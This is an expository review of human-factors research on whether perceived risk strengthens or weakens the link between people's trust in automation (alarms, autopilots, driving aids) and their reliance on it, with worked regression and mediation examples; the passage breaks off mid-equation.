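# How perceived risk changes the link between trust in automation and reliance on it

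## What trust, reliance, risk and moderation mean

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Examples include autopilots, alarms, cruise control, route planners and AI systems that recommend a diagnosis. With most of these, a person stays in charge and can follow the system, check it, overrule it or switch it off. Researchers who study trust in automation try to explain which of these options people choose. They work mainly in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and have borrowed much of their theory from research on trust between people.

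People sometimes rely on automation where it fails, which researchers call misuse, and sometimes reject automation that works, which they call disuse. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, opens with examples of both. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 did not take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which reduced the benefit the controllers might have brought.

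Trust partly explains why people rely on automation. They generally use the automation they trust and leave the rest alone. But how closely reliance follows trust may depend on how much a person has to lose. People with nothing at stake can follow an aid out of convenience, whatever they think of it, and may act on their opinion of it only when a mistake would hurt. Or danger may make everyone check the aid, whether they trust it or not, so that trust no longer affects reliance. Experiments have found both patterns. Some of the disagreement is real, and some arises because researchers use the same terms for different things.

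### An attitude and a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and leaves that person vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. In *Trust in Online Technology*, Detweiler and Broekens say that someone needs trust when their goal depends on another agent, they feel they lack control over that agent, and they are unsure of both its ability and its good will. If the goal does not depend on the other agent, the question of trust does not arise. Researchers measure trust by asking people about it, often with a single question answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

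Reliance is behaviour. A person relies on an aid when they act on its output, or leave a task to it, without checking. Lee and See treat it for simplicity as a matter of switching automation on or off, but they note that it is often a question of degree: a driver can leave the steering to the car and still glance at the road every few seconds. Such glances are verification, that is, checking the aid against other information, and more verification means less reliance. Researchers measure reliance by watching, for instance with eye trackers or a log of when the driver takes the wheel. (Alarm researchers also use "reliance" for something narrower, taking no precaution while an alarm is silent.)

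Lee and See use a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein to place trust between belief and behaviour. Beliefs about the aid shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so other factors can intervene between them. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect reliance.

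Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) give an everyday example in *Trust Us*. A driver says that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour, but when it suggests a detour, she stays on her usual road. She expresses trust in the system but does not rely on it. The opposite also happens when a driver visiting an unfamiliar city thinks poorly of the system but follows every instruction because he has no map and nobody to ask. Someone who inferred trust from their routes alone would be wrong about both drivers.

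Fink, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Does Trust Even Matter?*, found a gap of this kind in the laboratory. They surveyed 444 people about autonomous vehicles and sorted them into high, moderate and low trust. They then offered 72 of them a choice between a ride in an autonomous vehicle and a ride with a human driver. Whatever their trust rating, 97% (all but two) chose the autonomous vehicle, which Fink and colleagues put down to curiosity and the immediate situation. This is a ceiling effect, because when nearly everyone makes the same choice, no attitude can predict who will choose what. Fink and colleagues suggest introducing the vehicles in controlled, low-risk settings. It remains open whether the same 72 people would have split by trust if the ride had looked dangerous.

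Some researchers use "trust" to mean the intention to rely on automation, or the behaviour itself, and write "behavioural trust" where others would write "reliance". Lee and See object that this usage hides what researchers want to study. If using an autopilot counts as trust, then a busy operator who switches it on to save effort trusts it by definition, and researchers can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of workload.

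Whether a person is right to trust or rely on an aid depends on calibration, the match between their trust or reliance and what the aid can do in the case at hand. Full trust in an aid that fails half the time is badly calibrated, and so is deep suspicion of one that never fails. People whose reliance follows their trust perfectly can still be badly calibrated if the trust is misplaced. Measuring how appropriate reliance is also presents problems.

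### Where risk enters the theories

Risk is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity. Stakes are the severity alone, or how much is lost if a decision goes wrong. Risk and stakes can vary separately. For example, a one in ten chance of losing 100 euros and a one in a hundred chance of losing 1,000 euros carry the same risk, but the stakes are ten times higher in the second case. Perceived risk is how risky a person judges the situation to be, which can differ from the risk that the world or an experimenter has set. Laboratory experiments cannot ethically expose participants to real danger, so most of the risk in them is usually perceived risk. Experimenters who describe a situation as "high risk" therefore still need to check whether participants felt that it was.

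The most influential account of how risk bears on trust comes from management research, in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's (1995) *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They note that earlier research had not settled whether risk was a cause of trust, a result of it, or the same thing. In their model, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which a person can have without taking any risk. The risk comes from acting on that willingness, as when a supervisor hands an important account to an employee instead of keeping it. She hands the account over if her trust in the employee exceeds the risk she perceives in the situation, and keeps it if the risk is greater.

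For that comparison to mean anything, the two sides must not contain the same thing, so Mayer and colleagues leave the employee out of perceived risk. It covers only what the supervisor believes about gains and losses apart from her relationship with this employee: how much the account is worth, say, or how forgiving the client is. Her doubts about the employee belong under trust. (They also keep trust apart from bets on nature. A farmer who plants in the hope of rain takes a risk but trusts nobody.)

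Mayer and colleagues propose only that risk-taking depends on both trust and perceived risk. If people rely only when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, however, the level of risk also affects how well trust predicts reliance. As an invented example, put trust and perceived risk on one scale from 1 to 7, and take a group whose trust runs from 3 to 6. If everyone perceives a risk of 2, everyone relies, so knowing a person's trust doesn't help predict whether they rely. At a perceived risk of 4.5, the more trusting members rely and the rest do not, so trust predicts reliance perfectly. At 7 nobody relies, and trust again doesn't help with prediction. More risk can therefore strengthen or weaken the link between trust and reliance, depending on where the group started. Under this rule, more risk cannot raise anyone's reliance, because it only increases the trust a person needs before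 relying.

That last consequence does not fit some uses of automation. Mayer and colleagues wrote about people, or at least parties who seem to act with a will of their own, and about situations where it was safer to keep the job oneself. With an automated aid, it may be more dangerous to do without it. Wisniewski and colleagues, who combine the two best-known definitions of trust in a single model for AI, also have the user weigh the aid against perceived risk, but by this they mean the gains and losses expected without the aid. In one of their examples, an accident has blocked every lane of the motorway and a navigation system suggests the next exit. The more risk the driver sees in staying on the motorway, the more reason she has to follow the system. Wisniewski and colleagues present their model as showing that Lee and See and Mayer and colleagues agree. That is fair as far as the role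 of trust is concerned, but the motorway example and the supervisor's account imply opposite effects of perceived risk on reliance.

*Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) treats risk as one of many influences on trust. It reviews experiments on people working with automated systems, published between 2002 and 2013, and sorts the findings into three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality and hardly changes within one session. Learned trust comes from past experience with similar systems and from how well the current one performs. Situational trust depends on the person's current state, such as mood or self-confidence, and on external conditions, such as workload, task difficulty, and the perceived risks and benefits of using the system.

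Ferronato (2022), in *The Perception of Benefits and Risks as External Variables of Situational Trust*, a dissertation that Bashir supervised, illustrates the external part of situational trust with two machines. Faulty cruise control may earn a driver a speeding ticket, whereas a faulty robotic arm in open-heart surgery may do far more harm, and the patient may trust it less as a result. Ferronato also points out that situational factors in the Hoff and Bashir model affect both trust itself and how much trust influences behaviour. Risk therefore does both in that model. In the threshold account of Mayer and colleagues, risk does only the second, by setting the level that trust must exceed before a person acts on it.

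Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022) argue that research on automation has treated risk as a single concept, although there are at least three kinds. Situational risk comes from the circumstances, such as an icy road or a close deadline. Relational risk comes from depending on a particular aid, which may, for example, have an outdated map. The third is the person's own propensity to take risks, which varies even among people using the same aid in the same situation. They report that, in the few relevant studies, the presence of risk and perceived situational risk affected how people used the automation, while perceived relational risk had a strong negative relationship with trust.

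The last of these findings is less informative than it looks. "How risky is it to depend on this system?" and "How much do you trust this system?" are nearly the same question, so their answers would be negatively correlated even without a causal link between risk and trust. Mayer and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding the trusted party from their definition of perceived risk. Situational risk also avoids it, because a driver can find a road frightening and still think the car steers very well.

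### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that "risk affects trust in automation" may mean any of four things, and a study that supports one may have no bearing on the others.

| Claim | What has to vary | What the researcher has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk changes trust | Risk | Trust |
| Risk changes reliance | Risk | Reliance |
| Risk changes how strongly trust predicts reliance (moderation) | Risk, and trust from person to person | Trust and reliance in the same people, at each level of risk |
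| Trust changes perceived risk | Trust, for example through the aid's record | Perceived risk, with the actual hazard held constant |

Only a claim of moderation involves trust, reliance and risk together. It also matters most to anyone who wants to predict behaviour from a trust questionnaire, because it concerns whether the questionnaire will still predict reliance when people perceive high risk.

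Many experiments don't measure enough to test whether perceived risk changes the link between trust and reliance. Pearson and colleagues (2016) criticised an earlier 40-participant study for not measuring trust in the human and automated sources of advice it compared. Data on reliance alone can show that people followed an aid more or less often, but not whether their trust in it had changed or whether the same level of trust had a stronger effect on their reliance.

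*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) is a useful example because it measured both trust and reliance but did not settle whether perceived risk moderates the link between them. Forty people drove a simulator whose automation kept the lane and the speed. They could watch videos on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, there was heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. Participants were also warned that half their pay for this drive depended on driving well, though everyone received the full amount. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times during each drive.

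On the risky drive, average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77. Drivers took over by hand an average of 3.32 times instead of 1.32, and the share of time they spent looking at the tablet dropped from about 42% to 27%. These large differences support the claims that risk lowered trust and that it lowered reliance. They don't show moderation, because trust and reliance can both fall without any change in the relationship between them. Ebinger and colleagues tested each difference separately. To find moderation, they would have had to test whether drivers with more trust also watched more video, and whether that relationship was stronger or weaker in the rain.

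Two features of the design make even the simpler claims slightly less certain. Everyone drove the safe route first, although Ebinger and colleagues point out that trust usually grows with use, so this order should have made a fall in trust harder to find. The swerves are a bigger problem. Rain and money raise situational risk, but a car that drifts towards the marking gives the driver a reason to doubt the car, which is relational risk. Part of the fall in trust may be an ordinary response to a car that drives worse.

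The reverse claim, that trust changes perceived risk, is common in research on electronic commerce. A customer can neither guarantee nor monitor what an online shop will do, and *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping* lists several studies that treat trust as reducing risk for inexperienced buyers. The idea also applies to machines, since a passenger who trusts the autopilot may find the same storm less frightening. A negative correlation between trust and perceived risk is consistent with trust lowering perceived risk, but also with perceived risk lowering trust. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to manipulate one of the two variables, for instance by showing half the participants a good record for the autopilot and half a poor one, and then asking all of them how dangerous the same storm looks.

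### Moderation as an equation

A moderator is a variable that changes the strength or direction of the relation between two others. It differs from a mediator, through which one thing affects another, as when an aid's errors lower trust and lower trust reduces reliance. The usual way to test for moderation is a regression with a product term:

R = b0 + b1T + b2K + b3TK

R is reliance, T is trust and K is risk, coded 0 for low and 1 for high. The slope of trust, which is how much reliance rises with each extra point of trust, is b1 + b3K. When risk is low, the terms with K are zero and the equation reduces to R = b0 + b1T, so the slope is b1. When risk is high, the slope is b1 + b3. The moderation is b3, the difference between the two slopes. If b3 is zero, the slope is the same at both levels of risk, even if risk raises or lowers reliance overall.

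In the same equation, going from low to high risk changes reliance by b2 + b3T. If b3 is not zero, this change depends on trust, so the effect of risk on reliance can only be stated for a given level of trust.

Suppose, as an invented example, that R is the percentage of trials on which people follow the aid, T is their trust on a scale from 1 to 7, and b0 = 20, b1 = 2, b2 = −30 and b3 = 6. Each point of trust then adds 2 percentage points of reliance under low risk and 8 under high risk.

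| Trust (T) | Reliance at low risk | Reliance at high risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 6% | −18 |
| 4 | 28% | 22% | −6 |
| 5 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 6 | 32% | 38% | +6 |

People with little trust all but abandon the aid when the situation becomes risky. People with a lot of trust turn to it more. At a trust of exactly 5 risk makes no difference. (The straight lines are a simplification: at a trust of 1 the equation gives −2% under high risk, which is impossible, and for real percentages researchers often use models that stay between 0 and 100.)

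Suppose that three laboratories run this experiment and each reports only average reliance. The first recruits sceptics, whose trust averages 3, and finds that risk lowers reliance by 12 points. The second recruits people whose trust averages 5 and finds no effect. The third recruits enthusiasts, whose trust averages 6, and finds that risk raises reliance by 6 points. The same moderating effect produces all three results, because the change in average reliance depends on how much the people in the sample trust the automation. A reader who saw only the averages would think the results contradicted each other, and might look for the cause in the tasks or the instructions.

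The coefficient b2 is the effect of risk on reliance when trust is zero. The trust scale starts at 1, so a b2 of −30 does not mean that risk generally cuts reliance by 30 points. Researchers often subtract the average trust from every score before they fit the equation, so that b2 becomes the effect of risk on a person of average trust. In the sample of enthusiasts, this would change b2 from −30 to +6 without changing any predictions.

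Another common shortcut is to test trust separately at each level of risk, find a significant relation under high risk but not under low risk, and conclude that risk moderates the effect of trust. The two slopes may differ only by chance. The conclusion requires b3 to differ reliably from zero, and estimating b3 usually takes more participants than estimating an average difference. Even a reliable b3 shows only that risk changes how trust predicts reliance, not that it changes what trust causes. Experimenters can assign people to high or low risk, but they mostly measure trust rather than assign it, and trusting people may differ from wary ones in experience or in how hard they want to work.

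Risk may also change trust while moderating its effect on reliance, which makes average reliance even harder to interpret. In the invented example, a person with a trust of 6 follows the aid on 32% of trials under low risk. If danger left her trust unchanged, she would follow it on 38%. But if danger also lowered her trust to 4, a drop about the size that Ebinger and colleagues saw in their drivers, she would follow it on only 22%, because each point of lost trust lowers her reliance by 8 percentage points. A researcher who recorded only her reliance would see it fall by 10 percentage points and conclude that danger makes people rely on the aid less, even though danger would have increased her reliance if her trust had stayed at 6.

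## An alarm experiment in which trust mattered only under high risk

Few experiments have measured trust and behaviour in the same people at more than one level of risk. One that did, using a flight simulator and an alarm, first appeared in Eric Chancey's doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), and then in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Handley and colleagues, 2017). Trust helped explain how people responded to a faulty alarm, but only among those who faced a penalty for doing badly. The researchers who later had people work at a virtual height cited this result, along with two older studies, as evidence that trust predicts behaviour only if people are vulnerable.

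### Two ways of depending on an alarm

An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss). People can depend on an alarm in two ways: compliance, which means responding when it sounds, and reliance in the alarm sense, which means taking no precaution while it is silent. A pilot who starts the engine-failure checklist whenever the engine warning lights up is complying. If she stops looking at the engine gauges because the warning light is off, she is relying on it in the alarm sense. Both count as reliance in the ordinary sense, as long as she doesn't check the alarm against anything else.

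In theory, compliance and reliance should be affected by different errors. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, explain this with two probabilities. The positive predictive value is the probability that something is wrong when the alarm sounds, and false alarms lower it. The negative predictive value is the probability that all is well when the alarm is silent, and misses lower it. A person needs only the first to decide whether to answer an alarm, and only the second to decide whether to look around when the alarm is silent. Some researchers had therefore suggested that people have two types of trust in an alarm, one in its signals and one in its silences.

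Wiczorek and colleagues found that people do not keep the two fully separate. Sixty students searched blurred images of nine digits for the digit 3. Two seconds before each image, a red light signaled that a 3 was present or a green light signaled that it was absent. For some students, the red lights were always 90% correct, while the green lights were either 75% or 95% correct. For the others, the green lights were fixed at 90% and the red lights varied. The researchers measured how much each light changed a student's readiness to report a 3, compared with blocks that had no lights.

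The accuracy of the green lights made no difference to compliance with the red ones. But when false alarms left only 75% of the red lights correct, students complied with them less and also stopped using the green lights, although 90% of those were still right. One explanation the researchers offer is that people fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them take precautions.

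Chancey and his colleagues also doubted that there were two types of trust. They proposed that trust affects behaviour only when a person faces an obvious choice about whether to depend on the alarm and something is at risk. A sounding alarm presents such a choice, because the person must act on it or ignore it, but silence doesn't prompt a decision. Trust should therefore help explain why false alarms reduce compliance, but not why misses make people more careful during silences.

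The two publications describe the second condition differently. Chancey's dissertation refers to the risk of not depending on the alarm, whereas the article by Chancey and colleagues refers to the risk of depending on it. Alarms involve both risks. Someone who ignores a true alarm leaves a fault uncorrected, and someone who answers a false one has less time for flying. The article's wording matches the theory of Mayer and colleagues, in which the risk lies in depending on the other party, while the dissertation's wording is closer to the example of the blocked motorway, where doing without the aid was more dangerous.

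### The flight task and the threat

Eighty-eight people flew a simulated aircraft as their main task while also using an alarm system. Everyone used two versions of the system, one 90% reliable and the other 60% reliable. Some participants had a system prone to false alarms, and the rest had one prone to misses. The researchers could therefore compare the same person's behaviour at both reliability levels, but had to compare different people to see the effect of error type.

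They also studied risk by comparing two groups of people. They told half the participants that poor performance would prolong the session without extra pay, and gave the other half no such warning. The warning raised situational risk without making the alarm worse. This is an advantage over the driving experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, in which the risky drive also had a car that swerved.

Participants rated their trust on a questionnaire with three parts, based on a distinction by Lee and See. Performance is what the automation does, such as how often the alarm is right. Process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. A pilot might think an alarm performs badly but still believe its designers meant it to protect her, or find it accurate without understanding why it goes off.

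### How trust can carry an effect

The researchers wanted to know whether false alarms changed behaviour by lowering trust. This is a question about mediation. Two equations describe the simplest case:

T = a0 + aE

R = c0 + cE + bT

E is 0 for an alarm with few false alarms and 1 for an alarm with many, T is trust, and R is compliance, the percentage of alarms that a person answers. The coefficient a is the change in trust that the extra false alarms produce. The coefficient b is the difference in compliance associated with each additional point of trust among people with the same alarm. The product ab is the indirect effect, the part of the false alarms' effect on compliance that occurs through trust. The rest of that effect, c, is the direct effect.

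In an invented example, extra false alarms lower trust by 2 points, each point of trust raises compliance by 8 percentage points, and c is −10. Compliance then falls by 26 percentage points, 16 of them because of lower trust. The other 10 might come from people who, whatever they feel about the alarm, have noticed that answering it is rarely useful.

Hayes and Preacher (2013) recommend studying mediation together with moderation, a combination known as moderated mediation. *Addressing Moderated Mediation Hypotheses* (Preacher, Rucker and Hayes, 2007) sets out methods for estimating conditional indirect effects, which are the values of the indirect effect at particular levels of a moderator. The alarm experiment has two such values, one for the low-risk group and one for the high-risk group.

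Risk can change the indirect effect by acting on a, on b or on both. The invented figures below show two ways to get the same result.

| What risk changes | Group | Trust lost through false alarms | Compliance lost per point of trust | Compliance lost through trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much trust affects compliance | Low risk | 2 points | 1 percentage point | 2 percentage points |
| | High risk | 2 points | 8 percentage points | 16 percentage points |
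| How much false alarms affect trust | Low risk | 0.25 points | 8 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| | High risk | 2 points | 8 percentage points | 16 percentage points |

In the upper half of the table, risk strengthens the link between trust and compliance. In the lower half, a one-point difference in trust goes with the same difference in compliance in both groups, and risk only makes false alarms affect people's judgement of the system more. A researcher who reported only the last column could not tell these two cases apart, but a trust questionnaire would predict behaviour better under high risk only in the first.

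### What trust carried

Of the two behaviors, the false-alarm rate affected only compliance and the miss rate affected only reliance in the alarm sense, which fits the idea of two separate processes. The analyses of trust did not fit that idea. Chancey and colleagues report that, across the whole sample, trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance but not the effect of misses on reliance in the alarm sense.

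For misses, the researchers also had positive evidence that trust played no part. A non-significant result in an ordinary test could just mean that the sample was too small. They used a Bayesian analysis to compare how well the data fit models with and without mediation, and the data favoured the model without it. This supports their argument that trust affects reliance only when people have an obvious choice to make. People became less willing to depend on the alarm's silence when it missed things, but differences in their trust did not account for the change.

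When the researchers analyzed the two risk groups separately, trust mediated the effect of false alarms only in the high-risk group. In that group, people who received many false alarms became less convinced that the system was there to help them (perceived purpose), which helped to explain how often they responded to its alarms (compliance). Their view of how the system worked (perceived process) helped to explain what they did while it was silent (reliance, in the alarm sense).

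The second of these findings looks odd because the false-alarm rate had no overall effect on reliance in the alarm sense. But an indirect effect can exist without an overall one if something else offsets it. For instance, frequent false alarms might lower trust, giving people a reason to check the gauges during silences, but also take up the time they would need for checking. The overall figure also combines both risk groups, so it could hide an effect that occurred in only one. Even so, an indirect effect of this type is less convincing than one that explains part of an observed change in behaviour.

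Chancey's dissertation also examined the order in which the three aspects of trust (performance, process and purpose) might influence one another. In these analyses, false alarms first affected the system's perceived performance, which affected the other aspects and, through them, behaviour. This order makes sense for people new to an alarm, since they can see whether it is right before they know much about how it works. However, the order is an assumption of the statistical model. Ratings of the three aspects from the same questionnaire tend to be correlated, so a different order can often fit them about as well.

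### Whether risk made the difference

As with slopes, finding an indirect effect in one risk group but not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. Suppose that trust accounts for a loss of 10 percentage points of compliance under high risk and 5 points under low risk, each with a standard error of 4. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 18 under high risk and from about −3 to 13 under low risk, so only the first excludes zero. But the difference between the groups is 5 points, with an interval from about −6 to 16, so the data would be compatible with no difference or with a large one in either direction.

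(These intervals assume a normal distribution. Products of two coefficients usually have a lopsided one, so researchers often recalculate the effect in thousands of samples drawn at random from their own data. They can do the same for the difference between the groups.)

The abstracts of the dissertation and the article both report the result separately for each risk group and mention no test of the difference between groups. Without such a test, the experiment shows that trust mediated an effect of false alarms among people under threat, but doesn't establish whether trust mattered less to everyone else. Even a reliable difference between the indirect effects would not show whether risk had changed the effect of false alarms on trust or the effect of trust on the outcome. Higher reliability generally led to higher trust, but errors may have affected trust more in one risk group than in the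 other.

The small sample adds to the uncertainty. The experiment had 88 people and varied two factors between them, so each combination of risk and error type had about 22 people if the researchers divided them evenly. Everyone used both levels of reliability, which makes the effect of reliability easier to detect but helps less in comparing people under threat with people under no threat. In a dissertation that simulated analyses of moderated mediation, Fossum concluded that many published analyses may have too few participants for adequate statistical power. The median sample in these published analyses is 285.

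Small samples can produce false positives as well as missed effects, particularly when researchers can look for an effect in several places. Three aspects of trust, two types of error, two behaviours and two risk groups allow up to 24 indirect effects. If none of these effects existed and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about one test would still come out positive. A different aspect of trust also mediated each effect, and the general claim that risk makes trust important does not explain why purpose should matter when the alarm sounds and process when it is silent. The pattern would be much more credible if researchers predicted it before running a new experiment and then found it.

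The result is worth taking seriously because the researchers had specified the conditions under which trust should matter, and the contrast between false alarms and misses came out as they expected. Random assignment to the two risk groups also makes it unlikely that one group was more trusting to begin with. The result is a promising sign that risk moderates the link between trust and reliance, but it doesn't prove that trust has no effect without risk.

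### Alarm studies without a threat

The two older studies appear to fill this gap, because neither manipulated risk and neither found that trust mediated the effect of an alarm's properties. Ernesto Bustamante published the first in 2009. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) report in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* that he used structural equation models, which estimate several such effects at once, and found little evidence that trust mediated the effect of alarm characteristics on people's responses. They take his result to mean that people mainly reason about which response is to their advantage.

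Wiczorek and Manzey tested this idea in a simulated chemical plant. Their 56 participants ordered chemicals while monitoring containers of the finished product. A red light indicated that a container's contents had the wrong molecular weight, and a green light indicated that they were fine. Participants could press a repair button or leave the container alone, but could not check whether the light was right. The researchers divided them into five groups of 10 to 12, for whom 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the red lights were correct.

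Participants first practised on 100 containers and heard a sound after each wrong decision, so they could learn how good the alarm was. They then estimated its reliability, rated their trust, and completed two 13-minute blocks without feedback on individual decisions. The analysis used behaviour from the second block and the trust ratings given just before it, so trust was at least measured before the behaviour it was meant to explain.

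People answered more alarms when they thought the alarms were more reliable (the correlation was 0.65). Perceived reliability had a weaker correlation with trust (0.30), as did trust with the response rate (0.35). These figures make it possible to work out roughly how much trust could have carried. In standardised units, a is 0.30. Among people who perceive the same reliability, b is

(0.35 − 0.30 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.30²) = 0.17

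The indirect effect is therefore about 0.05 out of a total effect of 0.65, so trust would account for roughly 8% of the relation between perceived reliability and behaviour. With only 56 people, b could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.04 and 0.38, which is consistent with either no mediation or a modest amount. The data suggest that trust, as the researchers measured it, did not mediate most of the effect.

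The trust measure may be part of the reason. Trust was lowest in the group whose alarms were right half the time. It was higher when 90% were right, and also somewhat higher when only 10% were. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings mainly reflected how predictable the alarms were. If so, some people gave fairly high ratings to alarms they could safely ignore, while others gave high ratings to alarms they always answered. A mediation analysis that tests for a straight-line relation between trust and compliance would then underestimate the role of trust.

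The researchers attribute the missing mediation to participants' inability to check the alarms. People who can compare an alarm with the underlying data may learn how it works, which would give them a basis for trusting the process. People who can't make that comparison know only the alarm's record, and may decide by weighing the consequences of each response (the expected-value rule). But participants did not follow this rule perfectly. When they thought the alarms were mostly false, they responded to about the same share of alarms as they believed to be true. If 30% of alarms are true, someone who ignores all of them is right 70% of the time, whereas someone who responds to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time.

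Whether this was a low-risk experiment is also debatable. Participants received 7 euros for taking part and up to 8 more depending on their performance, so more than half of the maximum payment was at stake. They gained 2 points for each correct decision about a container and lost 2 for each wrong one. If performance pay creates risk in a driving simulator, as Ebinger and colleagues assumed, it should also do so in a simulated chemical plant.

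On that view, Wiczorek and Manzey's result counts against the claim that trust guides behaviour whenever people have something to lose. One could reply that losing part of a bonus feels less serious than having to stay late, or that people who can earn points think about gains more than about danger. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on perceived risk, which the experiment did not measure. It also had no comparison group with fixed pay, so it can't show how risk changes the effect of trust. The same applies to Bustamante's study if nobody in it faced a different level of risk.

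An earlier experiment by Chancey conflicts more directly with the claim that trust matters only under high risk. For his master's thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response Behaviors*, Chancey (2013) gave 44 people a similar flight task and alarm system. Reliability was again 90% or 60%, and the errors were mainly false alarms or mainly misses. The summary of the design mentions no manipulation of risk, yet trust partially mediated the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system.

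The 2015 article of the same title explains that participants rated their trust halfway through the session, before the behaviour the ratings were meant to predict. Trust did not mediate the effect of reliability on reaction speed, or any effect of error type on speed or agreement. These mixed results led Chancey to warn against treating trust as the main explanation for people's responses. But they show that trust can mediate some of the effect of reliability when nobody has threatened the participants with a longer session. The low-risk group of the later experiment also had 44 people, so the absence of mediation there may be partly due to chance or to the different measures of trust and behaviour.

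### Whether a longer session is a risk

A longer session is a small risk, since a student loses perhaps an hour. The results may therefore not apply to a pilot who could die by ignoring a warning. However, the theory concerns perceived risk, and participants may care more about an unpaid hour than about an imaginary plane crash.

Researchers at Old Dominion University, where Chancey had done his doctorate, checked this in an experiment published in 2020. They recruited 40 people for a flight simulation and told half of them that poor performance would mean a longer session, though they did not carry out the threat. The threat increased perceived risk considerably. Participants under threat rated the risk at 44.4 on average, on a scale from 5 to 60, compared with 30.0 for the others. But 30 is near the middle of the scale, so the "low-risk" group still saw some risk in the task.

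Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of the screen while they watched four engine gauges. An alarm helped them monitor the gauges. Each 20-minute block had 14 correct alarms and 6 false ones (70% correct), with no misses. To increase the workload, the researchers made the target need more correction in one block than in the other.

The threat had no clear effect on trust overall, but it made a difference in combination with the tracking task. Under threat, the average rating of the alarm's performance was slightly higher in the harder block than in the easier one (48.5 against 45.2), while without the threat it was slightly lower (42.8 against 46.3). The data were about 4.6 times as likely under a model with this interaction as under one without it, which is moderate evidence. The evidence for a similar pattern in ratings of process was weaker. Ratings of purpose,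 the aspect of trust that mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance in Chancey's high-risk group, showed no clear effect.

Even the description "under high workload" needs some caution. Participants rated the harder block about as demanding as the easier one, although their eyes returned from the gauges to the tracking task more often in the harder block. The threat raised perceived risk a great deal and trust a little in one condition, but the researchers found no substantial effect on where people looked, how fast they responded or how many errors they made. They did not test whether trust predicted behaviour more strongly among the people under threat, so the result that made Chancey's experiment important still needs to be replicated.

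## A driving experiment in which risk weakened the effect of trust

In *How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver behavior*, University of Michigan researchers Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues (2021) report a driving simulator experiment in which trust made less difference to what drivers did when the car's warnings were unreliable or the road was foggy. This is nearly the reverse of the alarm experiment by Chancey and colleagues, where trust helped explain behaviour only among people under threat. The two results may still be compatible, since risk can strengthen or weaken the link between trust and behaviour depending on where a group starts.

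The Michigan researchers distinguish internal risk, which comes from the automation, from external risk, which comes from the driving situation. These correspond roughly to relational and situational risk. *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Petersen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), an early report on the project, defines both as forms of uncertainty. This definition is looser than probability multiplied by severity, because a driver can be uncertain about something harmless.

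Based on earlier research, Petersen and colleagues expected internal risk to lower trust and make it more important, and external risk to raise both trust and reliance. Only the prediction that internal risk would lower trust clearly held up.

### The drive, the warnings and the points

The final article reports on 37 licensed drivers, who each drove under all four combinations of reliable or unreliable warnings and good or poor visibility. The 2018 report describes the set-up in detail but gives a sample of 36, so other details may also have changed before publication.

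Each drive lasted about ten minutes. The simulated car kept its speed and lane on a divided highway, and ten times per drive it came upon a stopped vehicle, either in its own lane or in the other. About eight seconds before reaching the vehicle, the car played the message "stopped vehicle ahead", followed by "take control now" or "no action needed". The car could not steer around obstacles. If the driver did nothing about a vehicle in the same lane, the car made an emergency stop.

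Meanwhile, drivers searched a touchscreen for a letter Q among many Os. They earned one point for each Q they found and lost 25 points for each collision or emergency stop. Everyone received 15 dollars, and the best performers in each condition were to get a bonus, so drivers risked losing only the chance of extra money.

The researchers varied internal risk by making the warnings either always right or right 70% of the time. All the errors were false alarms, placed at the second, third and fifth encounters because early failures tend to affect trust more than later ones.

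The researchers used fog to increase external risk. In clear weather, drivers could see about 1,000 feet (300 metres) ahead, which gave them 14 seconds before they reached a stopped vehicle. In fog, they could see about 500 feet and had 7 seconds.

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues related trust to how much drivers monitored the road and how well they did on the search task. A driver who monitors less relies on the car more. Search performance is a less direct measure of reliance. Drivers who leave the road to the car have more time for the screen, but some of them are slow at finding a Q. Comparing each driver across four drives helps, because a slow searcher is presumably slow in all of them.

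### Two separate moderating effects

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues found that drivers who trusted the automation more performed better on the search task and monitored the road less. Unreliable warnings weakened the link between trust and search performance, and fog weakened the link between trust and monitoring.

| | Trust and search performance | Trust and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| General direction | More trust, better performance | More trust, less monitoring |
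| With unreliable warnings | Weaker relation | No significant change |
| In fog | No significant change | Weaker relation |

An equation with two moderators can express the whole pattern:

Y = b0 + b1T + b2U + b3F + b4TU + b5TF

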